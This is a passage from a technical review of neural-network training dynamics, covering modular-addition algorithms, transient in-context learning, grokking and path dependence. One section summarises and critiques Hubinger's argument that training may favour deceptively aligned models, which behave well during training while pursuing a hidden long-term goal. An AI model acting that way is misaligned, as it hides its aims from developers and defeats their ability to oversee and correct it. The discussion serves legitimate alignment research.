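Zhong and colleagues then varied both the width of the network and the strength of attention, which they adjusted continuously between these two cases. Weak attention led to pizzas and strong attention to clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to produce a clock. They attribute this to the balance between attention, which can multiply, and the linear layers, which gain more from extra width. Architecture did not fully determine the solution, since after several tries they also obtained a pizza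 from a very wide network with ordinary attention. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles.

These experiments do not show whether training speed determines which algorithm a network learns. All the main runs used a learning rate of 0.001 and lasted 20,000 steps, and only the architecture and the random starting weights differed. The boundary could reflect a race in which stronger attention makes the clock algorithm form faster, but the researchers didn't measure how fast either algorithm forms on its own. The closest evidence comes from one network with ordinary attention that they followed through training. A pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually disappeared. If that is typical, the result depends on training time as well as architecture, and the algorithm that forms first may not last.

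Researchers also disagree about how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Because 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors as 15 can, but neurons can still respond to roughly evenly spaced numbers. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, a group of neurons responded to numbers about 3.9 (59/15) apart. Each group narrows down the answer, and several groups together identify it. Clock networks showed the same pattern.

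Both descriptions can be correct, because they apply at different levels of detail. A clock and a pizza differ in their scores and gradients but may share the same general plan. The task has only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, all of which were in either the training or the validation set, so two networks that have fully learned it give the same answer for every pair. Modular addition is therefore useful for studying internal differences between solutions, but poorly suited to studying how they differ on new inputs.

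### In-context learning that appears and fades

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights (in-context learning), or answer from what their weights stored during training (in-weights learning). In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a task that either strategy can solve and tracked which one transformers used.

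Each training sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters.

The researchers used two tests to tell the strategies apart. In one, they replaced the labels in each sequence with 0 and 1 at random, so the network could work out the correct label only from the examples in the sequence. In the other, the sequence contained no example of the character being tested, so the network had to rely on memory.

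In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling and in-weights learning slowly increased. Earlier work by Chan and colleagues in the same setting did not show the decline because training stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. The new runs lasted up to 50 million steps. Even the longest runs used only 1.6 billion sequences (50 million batches of 32) out of about 10²⁷ possible ones, so they were not repeating a small set of sequences.

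The researchers varied many features of the model and data:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider layers | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More images per character | Higher peak, but a steeper decline |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Much later peak, slow decline |
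| A few characters extremely common | Never appeared |
| A penalty on large weights | No decline within the runs, unless the penalty was too strong |

The effect of weight decay suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Applying weight decay only to the attention layers did not stop in-context learning from declining, but applying it only to the layers that probably store the memorised labels reduced the decline. This supports the idea that in-context learning fades because memorisation displaces it.

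The effect of model width is further evidence of competition. Extra width slowed the decline only when both strategies were available, perhaps because a wider model has room for both. It didn't consistently help models trained on data that only in-context learning could solve.

Singh and colleagues varied training time but used the same learning-rate schedule in every run. They warn that small language models could lose their ability to learn in context if trained for very long. They did not test language models, however, and language has many words, most of them rare. In their experiments, these conditions delayed the decline of in-context learning.

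### Why the faster strategy does not last

In the two-pathway example, the faster pathway keeps its lead permanently. In-context learning also emerges first, but it later loses its lead. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, investigated this difference in a model small enough to analyse in detail. The model had two attention-only layers and was trained on 12,800 characters at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Each sequence contained two labelled examples, one of which matched the final image.

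In the strategy that took over, the model remembered which label belonged to a character but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. At the end of training, it chose the right label from the two in the sequence 98.7% of the time, even when the label stood next to the wrong image. When the label was missing, accuracy was about 0.08%. The researchers call this hybrid strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning".

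Swapping the two labels in a sequence showed which strategy dominated. A model that learns in context follows the swapped labels, while one that uses the hybrid strategy gives the label it has memorised. In-context learning dominated at first, the two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the hybrid dominated after that.

In both strategies, the second layer finds and copies a label, but the first layer's role changes. During in-context learning, it connects each label to the image before it, and later each label mostly attends to itself. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the model barely changed the model's behavior, except at the very start of training. Freezing the first layer at some point in training kept the balance between the strategies where it was.

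Sharing a layer can also help in-context learning emerge. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the model got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when given a fixed second layer from a model that had already learned the hybrid. In a stricter test, the second layer came from a model trained only on data suited to the hybrid. This worked only if that model had seen between about 10 million and 32 million sequences.

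The researchers also took models trained only on data suited to the hybrid and switched them to data that allowed both strategies. In-context learning appeared for a while if the switch came early, but never appeared if it came late. These runs varied the data and the timing of the switch, not the learning rate.

Singh and colleagues summarised their explanation in a small mathematical model of two mechanisms that share some parts and compete over the rest. One mechanism is slower because it has more weights to learn. If both can reduce the loss to zero, the faster one stays permanently, as in the two-pathway example. If the faster one leaves a small loss, the slower one keeps growing and eventually replaces it. They mention earlier work by Saxe and others, from 2022, which also found that the fastest pathway tends to dominate.

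A rough calculation with the two-pathway equation shows why the replacement can take so long. If the faster pathway leaves an error of 0.01 that only the slower one can remove, and c₂ = 1, the slower pathway grows like e^(0.02t), with t in units of T. It takes about 170T to grow from 0.03 to 1, while the faster pathway, with c₁ = 2, took only about 2.3T to reach 90% of the output.

If this explanation is right, in-context learning should last when it can do the task as well as the hybrid can. In the original task it was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character. When the researchers made the matching example identical to the final image, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted after this change in the 12-layer model from the 2023 experiments, although the comparison run there had not completely lost in-context learning by the end. Since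 the change affected which strategy worked best without forcing the model to use either one, this is fairly strong evidence that a small difference in achievable loss causes the switch.

Other work supports parts of this account. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examined a two-layer transformer that had to complete a repeated pair of tokens. Almost all of its learning took place along four directions in weight space, three for in-context learning and one for in-weights learning. Training only four numbers, one for each direction, produced similar dynamics, so a model with four variables can capture the competition, at least in this simple setting. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers a more general explanation, a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. According to *Distinct mechanisms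 underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), relative learning speed explains only some of the changes in strategy as training data become more diverse, and the network's limited capacity may explain others.

### Stopping time and the learning rate

If training stops early, a deep linear network leaves part of the task unlearned. In the experiments on in-context learning, a model stopped early can already do well on its training data but use a different strategy on new inputs than it would after more training. When training stops can therefore determine which solution the network learns, if any model with a low enough loss counts as a solution.

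The learning rate could then matter indirectly, by determining how far a run gets in a given number of steps. The schedule in the 2023 experiments shows how large this effect might be. After the warmup, the learning rate at step t was

3 × 10⁻⁴ · √(4,000/t)

so the accumulated learning rate grew only with the square root of the number of steps. It was about 27 after 500,000 steps and about 270 after 50 million. A constant rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ would reach 270 after only 900,000 steps. If accumulated learning rate alone determined when in-context learning fades, a model trained at that constant rate could lose it more than fifty times sooner. Gradient noise and Adam's changing step sizes might upset this estimate, and neither set of experiments compared learning rates to find out.

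## Grokking and the choice between memorising and generalising

In the experiments on in-context learning, a transformer first learned one strategy and later switched to another. Grokking is a more extreme case. The network first memorises its training examples, which does not help it with new ones, and starts to generalise only after much more training. A higher learning rate may make the network generalise sooner, but it is harder to establish whether it also determines if the network generalises at all.

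### The experiments on modular addition

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on simple operations such as modular addition. The network sees some entries of the addition table and has to fill in the rest. In some of these experiments, accuracy on the unseen entries rose from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted the training entries. This took more training when the training set was smaller.

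*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined what such a network learns in the meantime. The trained network uses the clock algorithm from the previous section, which researchers also call a Fourier circuit because it represents numbers using sines and cosines. These networks each use three to eight frequencies at once.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases: memorisation, formation of the circuit for the general algorithm, and cleanup. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the circuit's parts form gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs is still poor, because the memorised answers add noise to the output. Accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the general algorithm becomes strong enough to compete with the memorised one.

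### Why weight decay favours the general solution

Once a network fits its training data, the loss gradient is small, but weight decay continues to shrink the weights, which penalises any solution that needs large ones. Memorising needs more weight for each additional example, while the Fourier circuit uses the same weights for every pair. Suppose that memorising one example adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, and that the circuit adds 1,000 however many examples there are. Weight decay then favours memorising until there are more than 1,000 examples.

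Varma and colleagues proposed an account of grokking in 2023 in which the general solution uses weights more efficiently but takes longer to learn. Nanda and colleagues expect grokking when there is just enough data to make generalising slightly preferable to memorising. They point out that the memorised solution is not necessarily the simpler one, since the network becomes more complex as it memorises.

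Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, describe the same process in terms of the overall size of the weights. Plotted against this size, the training loss typically looks like an L: it is high for very small weights and low everywhere beyond a certain point. The test loss looks like a U, so it is low only in between. A run that starts with large weights quickly reaches the flat part of the L, but on the wrong side of the U. If only weight decay acts there, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay coefficient. Shrinking from size w₀ to size w₁ then takes about

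ln(w₀/w₁) / (ηλ)

steps. Liu and colleagues used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) tracked the size of the weights in 20 runs on modular arithmetic. In all 14 runs with a noticeable delay between fitting the training data and generalising, the weights shrank during the delay, typically to 42% of their earlier size. The speed at which they shrank predicted when the network would generalise, but their size at the time of fitting did not.

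### From lazy to rich training

In a second account, the network memorises in the lazy regime, where its features stay close to their initial values, and generalises after moving to the rich regime. Kumar and colleagues (2024) showed that they could induce or remove grokking by controlling how lazy a network was. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains how weight decay could cause this move.

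They study networks with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, trained on squared error. The theory follows one component of the target, of size y. Let f be the amount of it that the network outputs, and k the strength with which the current features allow training to change f. Under gradient flow, leaving out constants that depend on how the loss is averaged,

df/dt = k(y − f) − 2λf

The first term fits the target. The second comes from weight decay, and it contains a 2 because the output depends on the product of two layers. As long as the features stay the same, f settles at

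f = y · k/(k + 2λ)

With k = 98λ, the network outputs 98% of the component. With k = 2λ, it outputs only half. This may be enough to classify every training example correctly, so training accuracy can be perfect while an error remains. That error continues to change the features:

dk/dt = a(y − f) − 2λk

where a is positive and, in the approximation, constant. Inserting the settled value of f gives

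dk/dt = 2λ[ay/(k + 2λ) − k]

When weight decay is weak, the features change at a rate roughly proportional to λ, so the number of steps until the network generalises is proportional to 1/(ηλ). Without weight decay, the error would shrink to zero and the features would stop changing. The theory also explains why accuracy jumps even though k grows smoothly, if many unseen examples become correct at nearly the same value of k.

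Pracher and colleagues checked the mechanism in a network trained on addition modulo 97. The periodic structure of its features became stronger between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had already levelled off for much of this period. They also trained 40 pairs of networks. In each pair, one network had a penalty during the first 3,000 steps that pushed its features towards those of a trained network. The penalised networks reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs of numbers after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Early features therefore affect when a network generalises, but the penalty changed many components at once, so the experiment doesn't test the equation for a single component.

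The timing law alone is weak evidence about whether features change during training. Pracher and colleagues cite 2026 work that derives the same dependence on 1/(ηλ) in linear models, whose features never change. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neurons. The move from lazy to rich training may explain grokking in neural networks, but delayed generalisation can occur without it.

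### When parts of the network learn at different speeds

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) attributes the delay in generalisation to a competition between two parts of the network. One part learns a representation of each number, and the other, the decoder, turns these representations into an answer. A powerful decoder can memorise answers even when the representations are disorganised, but the network generalises only if the representations have the right structure.

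The study mapped how training ends for different settings of the two parts, including their learning rates. The maps contain four phases:

- comprehension, where the network generalises without a long delay
- grokking, where it generalises late
- memorisation, where it fits only the training data
- confusion, where it does not even fit those

The network memorised when its decoder learned quickly and its representation learned slowly. Comprehension required the representation to learn faster than the decoder, though not too much faster. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, so the researchers suggest that it results from bad tuning.

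The ratio of the two learning rates can change the solution even under gradient flow, like the ratio of the pathway speeds in the previous section. Multiplying both rates by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so the result does not imply that slow training by itself leads to memorisation. Given the position of grokking on the maps, some of the memorising runs might have generalised if they had been trained for longer. The delay before generalisation may grow as the settings move away from comprehension, until it exceeds the length of the run.

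The frequencies of the Fourier circuit compete in a similar way. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "lottery ticket" mechanism to explain how particular frequencies emerge from random starting weights.

### Maps over learning rate and weight decay

Pracher and colleagues tested their theory by training networks on addition modulo 23 at every combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays. All 7,560 runs started from the same weights and lasted 24,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent. They counted a run as grokking if it ended above 90% accuracy on both training and unseen pairs, whether or not it had generalised late.

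At weak decay, the theory predicts that a run generalises once η × λ × steps reaches a certain value. The lowest learning rate needed to generalise within a fixed number of steps T is therefore proportional to 1/(λT). Plotted against λ on logarithmic axes, it is a line with a slope of −1.

| Boundary between memorising and generalising | Slope | Effect of doubling λ on the required η |
|---|---|---|
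| Simplest form of the theory | −1 | divided by 2 |
| Full formula, fitted to the measured boundary | −0.90 | divided by 1.87 |
| Measured | −1.17 | divided by 2.25 |

The prediction is roughly right, but the full formula is further from the measured slope than the simple one, even though the researchers adjusted its free parameters to this boundary. These parameters imply that k grows by only 0.03% between fitting the training data and generalising, but Pracher and colleagues say they do not measure how much the features grow. The map therefore supports the predicted timing much more than the proposed mechanism.

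The timing law also held among the runs that generalised, with accuracy on unseen pairs first reaching 10% at a step proportional to 1/(ηλ). A second map, made from 1,890 small transformers trained for 60,000 steps, looked similar, although transformers violate some of the theory's assumptions. The transformers that generalised typically reached 80% accuracy on unseen pairs when η × λ × steps was about 0.92.

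Kataria varied width, the share of the table used for training, learning rate and weight decay in 384 configurations. The networks had two hidden layers and trained for up to 150,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 generalised, and the time they took roughly followed

steps ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

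where H is the width and D the share of the table. Doubling the training data makes generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the learning rate makes it only 1.4 times faster.

With a weight decay of 1.0 or more, nearly all runs generalised at any learning rate. At 0.1, fewer than 60% did, and the learning rate mattered. For a fixed number of steps, Kataria's formula implies that the required learning rate is proportional to λ^(−1.28), since 0.64/0.50 = 1.28. This relationship is again somewhat steeper than the simplest theory predicts, even though the algorithm and network are different.

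The weak effect of the learning rate is harder to explain as a pure change of pace. If η only rescaled time, raising it tenfold would cut the number of steps before generalisation to a tenth. In Kataria's fit, the number falls only to about a third, so the learning rate summed over those steps is about three times as large in the faster run. Adam's changing step sizes may be responsible. The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that hadn't generalised by the end, which probably makes the learning rate look less important than it is.

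### Different final states or unfinished runs

A boundary on such a map can mean that the networks end in different states, or that some of them weren't trained for long enough. The theory of Pracher and colleagues predicts a boundary of each kind. The boundary at weak decay depends on the number of steps, so a network just below it would generalise if training continued. At strong decay, k levels off before it reaches the value needed for generalisation, so more training doesn't help. This second boundary separates different final states, but it depends only on the weight decay. In the theory, a learning rate can permanently prevent generalisation only if it is high enough to make training unstable, and then the network also fails to fit its training data.

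The theory partly assumes this conclusion, because it uses gradient flow, which treats η as a change of pace. The map also gives little independent support for the second boundary, because the boundary's fitted position, at a weight decay of 7 × 10⁻⁴, is exactly at the upper end of the range the researchers used for the fit.

Longer runs are a better test. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 together, at a learning rate of 0.001. Runs with weaker weight decay were given up to 250,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for the strongest. All runs with non-zero weight decay generalised. The table gives the average time they took to generalise on addition.

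| Weight decay λ | Steps until generalisation | η × λ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |

If all runs had stopped after 30,000 steps, the results would have shown a sharp boundary near λ = 0.3, although the networks on both sides were heading for the same kind of solution. For λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the product in the last column is nearly constant, as the timing law predicts. A product of this size means that weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights to e⁻⁹, or about a ten-thousandth, of their initial size. The gradient must therefore have kept rebuilding the weights throughout, so they did not merely shrink to the right size.

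Xu's results also weaken Kataria's interpretation of the boundary at 1.0. Kataria conjectures that the memorised solution is stable below this value, so networks would not generalise however long they trained. But many of Kataria's runs at lower values did generalise, and the others stopped at 150,000 steps. This limit explains the same pattern, including the influence of the learning rate when decay is weak.

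The boundary also varies widely between studies. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) puts it at a weight decay of 0.0158 for a four-layer transformer and 0.051 for a four-layer network without attention. Pooled runs on four operations gave 0.0077 for the small transformer. These thresholds are specific to the networks, tasks and training lengths used.

The task also affects whether a network memorises or generalises. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) maps training outcomes across learning rates and weight decays for x^y modulo m, with m between 97 and 1,997. As m grows, memorisation disappears from the map and comprehension covers more of it. Grokking occurs mainly at intermediate values of m. The study classifies runs by their accuracy at the end of training, so its memorisation phase may again include networks that would have generalised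 with more training.

Training without weight decay is the clearest case in which a network may end in a different final state. Xu's networks trained this way did not generalise in runs of up to 250,000 steps, and the theory of Pracher and colleagues predicts that they never would. But weight decay is not always necessary. According to Verma, Yıldırım reported in 2026 that transformers with uniform attention can bypass grokking without it.

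Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, examine final states directly. They add random noise to training and analyse the equilibrium that the network reaches, which doesn't depend on how quickly it got there. In one of their two models, the outcome depends on a quantity proportional to

n²/(σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise level, d the number of inputs and N the width. Below a critical value, no neuron specialises in the feature to be learned. Just above it some neurons do, much as droplets form in a vapour, and with still more data all of them do. Doubling σ² reduces the quantity to a quarter, and doubling the number of examples restores it.

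This suggests one way the learning rate could affect the final state. The noise in minibatch training grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B), so a high rate might keep a network below the critical value. But Rubin and colleagues use noise of equal strength in all directions, unlike SGD noise, and their main calculation doesn't include the gap between training and test accuracy that defines grokking.

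The evidence on the overall learning rate is mostly about when a network generalises. The learning rate affects whether this happens before training stops, but these experiments don't show that a slower run with the same weight decay would never generalise.

### Steady and delayed learning compared

A network that generalises late might learn something different from one that generalises sooner. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily. They kept the data, architecture, learning rate and weight decay the same and multiplied the starting weights by a factor w₀, because larger starting weights delay generalisation. They counted a run as grokking if the delay between fitting the training data and generalising was longer than the time it took to fit the data.

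The first task used the Ising model, the grid of up and down spins from the previous section. A small convolutional network trained on 300 examples had to classify 16 × 16 grids as ordered or disordered. Grokking began at about w₀ = 3. The second task was addition modulo 113. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 units trained on 70% of all pairs, and grokking began at about w₀ = 0.4.

In both tasks, the two kinds of network learned the same features. For the Ising grids, the final layer mostly tracked the energy. The grokked networks were less consistent, and in three of them some neurons followed the magnetisation instead. For addition, the researchers measured how strongly each hidden unit concentrates on particular frequencies. If w̃ᵢ are the Fourier components of its weights, the measure is

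Σ|w̃ᵢ|⁴ / (Σ|w̃ᵢ|²)²

which equals ½ when a unit uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally. The averages were 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones.

The networks differed in how efficiently they stored these features. The researchers set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, removing a growing share of them, and measured test accuracy along the way. If A is the average accuracy over all shares from 0 to 1, they define compressibility as

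c = 1/(1 − A)

so an average accuracy of 0.9 gives c = 10. In steadily trained addition networks, compressibility rose as w₀ fell. In grokked ones it didn't depend on w₀, and it was lower than in the most compressible steady ones.

The most compressible networks came from combining a small w₀ with ten times the usual weight decay. Manning-Coe and colleagues could remove 95% of the weights from such a network and lose only 5% in accuracy. They report compression 25 times that of the original model. They also report a factor of 5, relative to grokked networks in the abstract but to the best result at the usual weight decay in the body of the paper.

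These extreme cases don't fit the finding of identical features. The concentration on single frequencies fell by almost a factor of ten, so the Fourier structure was breaking down. With 30% more weight decay, the networks no longer learned. The other results have limits too. The advantage of steady training disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and the Ising networks showed no clear relation between w₀ and compressibility. Within the compressible range, networks that were easier to compress also had a higher training loss, so they weren't compared at matched loss.

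During the delay, the Fourier structure in the addition networks improved steadily while accuracy on new pairs stayed flat, as Nanda and colleagues had found. In the Ising networks, the features did not improve until the networks began to generalise. Before then, the weights moved almost straight towards zero, as they would under weight decay alone.

The experiment shows that a long delay doesn't always lead to different features. We can't infer the effect of a lower learning rate from it, because each task used only one learning rate and the starting weights can independently influence the solution.

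### Generalisation can collapse again

A network that has generalised may stop generalising if training continues for very long. Prakash and Martin described this late collapse, also called anti-grokking, in 2026. Verma looked for it in transformers trained on addition modulo 97 for 20,000 passes over the data, with five random starts at each of four weight decay values.

| Weight decay | Runs that still generalised at the end |
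|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 of 5 |

In one run that Verma followed in detail, with a weight decay of 1.0, test accuracy fell to 46%. Verma concludes that collapse is more common at higher weight decay, but only four of the 20 runs collapsed, which is too few to establish this. If the collapses were distributed at random among the runs, the group with the weakest decay would have had none about 28% of the time.

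Timing may explain part of any difference between the weakly and strongly decayed networks. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 1,090 passes to generalise, and those with 2.0 took about 83. By the end of the experiment, the first group had trained for about 18 times as long as it needed to generalise, and the second for about 240 times as long. The weakly decayed networks might therefore collapse with more training. All runs also used the same learning rate, so the experiment can't show whether a higher one causes an earlier collapse.

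The cause of the collapse is also uncertain. Prakash and Martin treat it as a form of overfitting and connect it with unusually heavy tails in the distribution of the weight matrices' eigenvalues. In Verma's networks, these heavy tails had already appeared when the networks began to generalise, so their presence didn't signal the later collapse. Too much weight decay causes a different failure. At a value of 10, all attention heads became identical.

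### Grokking in language-model pretraining

These experiments are only weak, indirect evidence that grokking occurs when language models are pretrained. Small networks grok after seeing the same few hundred or few thousand examples many times. In pretraining, almost every batch is new, so a model can't memorise most of its data first. Grokking is more plausible for passages that recur often in the data.

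Nanda and colleagues attribute grokking to a combination of limited data, regularisation and a phase transition, in which the network acquires an ability within a short stretch of training. Language models show such transitions too. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before, form abruptly. But an abrupt change isn't enough for grokking, because if the training data are always new, performance on training and test text should improve at about the same time.

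The language experiments of Liu and colleagues are closer to ordinary pretraining, but they show that researchers can induce grokking on a language task, not that it happens in ordinary pretraining. Verma explicitly limits the findings on thresholds and collapse to modular arithmetic. Fine-tuning for many passes over a small data set resembles the grokking experiments more closely than pretraining does.

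## How long the effects of early training last

A high initial learning rate can change which feature an image classifier learns first, but later training sometimes erases such early differences. For example, networks that grokked mostly ended up with the same features as networks that learned steadily. Path dependence is the extent to which the final model depends on such details of its training.

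### Order of learning or simplicity

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes two extremes of path dependence. With high path dependence, models that behave identically on the training data can generalise differently because they took different routes through training. To predict the result, one has to work out the order in which a model acquires knowledge and goals, and how much each step improves its performance. With low path dependence, similar training processes end at essentially the same simple solution, so one can ignore the route and ask which final model is simplest. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but expects reality to lie in between.

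If path dependence is high, researchers could inspect a model early in training and correct a bad goal before it becomes fixed, but if it is low, later training might undo the correction.

If path dependence is low, a fast or slow start has no lasting effect. Training speed could still matter through effects that continue until the end of training, such as a step size too large for training to settle in sharp minima. High path dependence would make it possible for a fast start to have lasting effects, but wouldn't show that it does. Under gradient flow, for example, the network goes through the same events in the same order at every learning rate, even if those events strongly affect the solution it learns.

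### The argument about deceptive alignment

Hubinger asks how likely training is to produce a deceptively aligned model, which has some long-term goal of its own and behaves as its developers intend during training only as a means to that goal. Developers can't identify such a model from its behaviour in training, so he compares three kinds of model, all of which understand what the developers want, and asks which kind training favours.

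- An internally aligned model has the intended goal itself.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of doing what the developers want, and relies on its knowledge of the world to find out what that is.
- A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal.

For high path dependence, Hubinger compares how a model could become internally, corrigibly or deceptively aligned. A model starts with rough proxies for the intended goal, such as moving right in a game where the coin it should collect is always at the right-hand edge. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect these proxies before it learns how its training works. Hubinger considers this unlikely because each refinement brings a smaller gain than the last. Corrigible alignment requires an accurate pointer to what the developers want, and every error in the pointer lowers performance. Deceptive alignment only requires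 an existing proxy to become a long-term goal. The model's ordinary planning then leads it to behave well in training, so the goal no longer affects the loss and training doesn't correct it.

For low path dependence, Hubinger compares how much information it takes to specify each goal. The intended goal may be complicated, and a pointer to it is shorter. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. But it needs extra reasoning each time it runs, so a preference for models that run quickly (rather than train quickly) would count against it. Hubinger expects such a preference to make models generalise worse, though. He cites translation models, where the smallest ones that fitted the training data did worst on new text.

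He concludes that training favours deception in both cases. In the comments, Robert Kirk disputed both arguments. He doubted that turning a proxy into a long-term goal is a small change. He also argued that a model probably develops an accurate representation of the intended goal because it already uses that representation to choose actions, so it need not understand the goal long before it starts pursuing it. A deceptive model also has to represent the intended goal to imitate it. An aligned model could refer to the same representation, so its goal would take no more information to specify. If models store goals and knowledge in the same form, this removes most of the difference in simplicity that the second argument depends on.

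David Johnston objected that the first argument doesn't involve path dependence. As he reads it, each step reduces the loss on all the training data, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Another commenter, ojorgensen, asked why the reasoning about the route training takes should stop applying when path dependence is low. One answer was that training might pass through a deceptive model and still reach an aligned one.

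Hubinger also roughly estimated a 60% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by deceptive alignment, but asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Paul Christiano called this figure "quite implausible", although he put the total risk from misalignment this century at about 20%.

Hubinger's argument is almost entirely conceptual. His evidence for high path dependence is mainly that fine-tuned language models generalise differently and that reinforcement learning gives variable results. His evidence for low path dependence is grokking and the similarity between trained networks and randomly sampled ones.

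### Changing a single weight

Experiments on image classifiers show that events early in training can have lasting effects. In 2019, Achille and colleagues reported that networks shown blurred images for too long at the start of training never fully recovered after the images became sharp. They called this early phase a critical period. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, then continued training two copies of it with different random batches. The copies ended up with a loss barrier between them only if they were made early in training.

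Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the randomness from this experiment. They changed the weights of one copy slightly, then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order. For a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the results depended strongly on when they made the change:

- At the start of training, a change of 0.01% of the initial scale of the weights led to large loss barriers. Changing a single weight was enough.
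- After 0.5% of training, the same changes led to much lower barriers.
- After half of training, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale still led to a barrier.

The copies reached similar accuracy, but they probably computed different functions. Reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers. Earlier and larger changes made the copies' internal representations less alike. Averaging the outputs of less similar copies gave better predictions, which suggests that those copies made different mistakes. Neither the barriers nor the distance between the copies grew exponentially, so the comparison with chaos in the paper's title has limits.

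Extending the warmup from 2% to 20% of training, which keeps the early learning rate lower, reduced this sensitivity, and so did larger batches. Adam and weight decay increased it. A wide, shallow network with a long warmup was even less sensitive, but a change at the very start still led to a barrier. A slow start therefore makes it more likely that two nearly identical runs reach the same basin, but these results don't show whether slow and fast starts favour different basins.

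If changing one weight can send a training run to another basin, two runs at different learning rates will probably end in different basins too, even if speed doesn't make any particular kind of solution more likely. To find an effect of speed, researchers therefore need several runs at each rate, and the differences between rates must exceed the differences among runs at the same rate.

Fine-tuning is usually more stable than training from scratch because it starts from weights that training has already shaped. Kwok and colleagues found this for networks trained on one set of photographs and fine-tuned on another, especially when the first stage was long. Language models did not always follow this pattern. The researchers fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model for classifying text, that had 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the tasks, the version with the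 most pretraining had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a text-generating model, less stable when it was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. In all these experiments, changes early in fine-tuning had larger effects than later ones.

### Learning tasks in a different order

Slightly changing the weights tests how sensitive training is, but developers are more likely to make large changes, such as reordering the data. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, a single-author preprint, Mutlu (2026) tested whether the effects of such a change fade, using small convolutional networks and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

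Two networks with the same starting weights learned the digits 0–4 and 5–9 in opposite orders, with ten passes over each group. Then both trained on all ten digits, using identical batches. Mutlu compared them with the score

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2

where CKA₁ and CKA₂ are the similarities of two hidden layers. Identical representations score 0.

Of 20 pairs, 16 reached nearly the same accuracy within 10,000 shared updates, with a gap of at most 0.2 percentage points and both networks at 97% or more. At that point, H averaged 0.139, and the two networks gave different answers on about 3% of the test images. Mutlu trained five pairs for longer:

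| Shared updates | Average H |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.153 |
| 25,000 | 0.163 |
| 50,000 | 0.190 |

The increase may be due to chance, but the difference clearly wasn't fading. It also appeared when both early tasks used all ten digits, upright in one task and rotated by 90 degrees in the other.

The practical consequences were small. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on their final hidden layers. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the networks that had started with digits 0–4 did better by 0.58 percentage points. With 500, the two groups were nearly equal.

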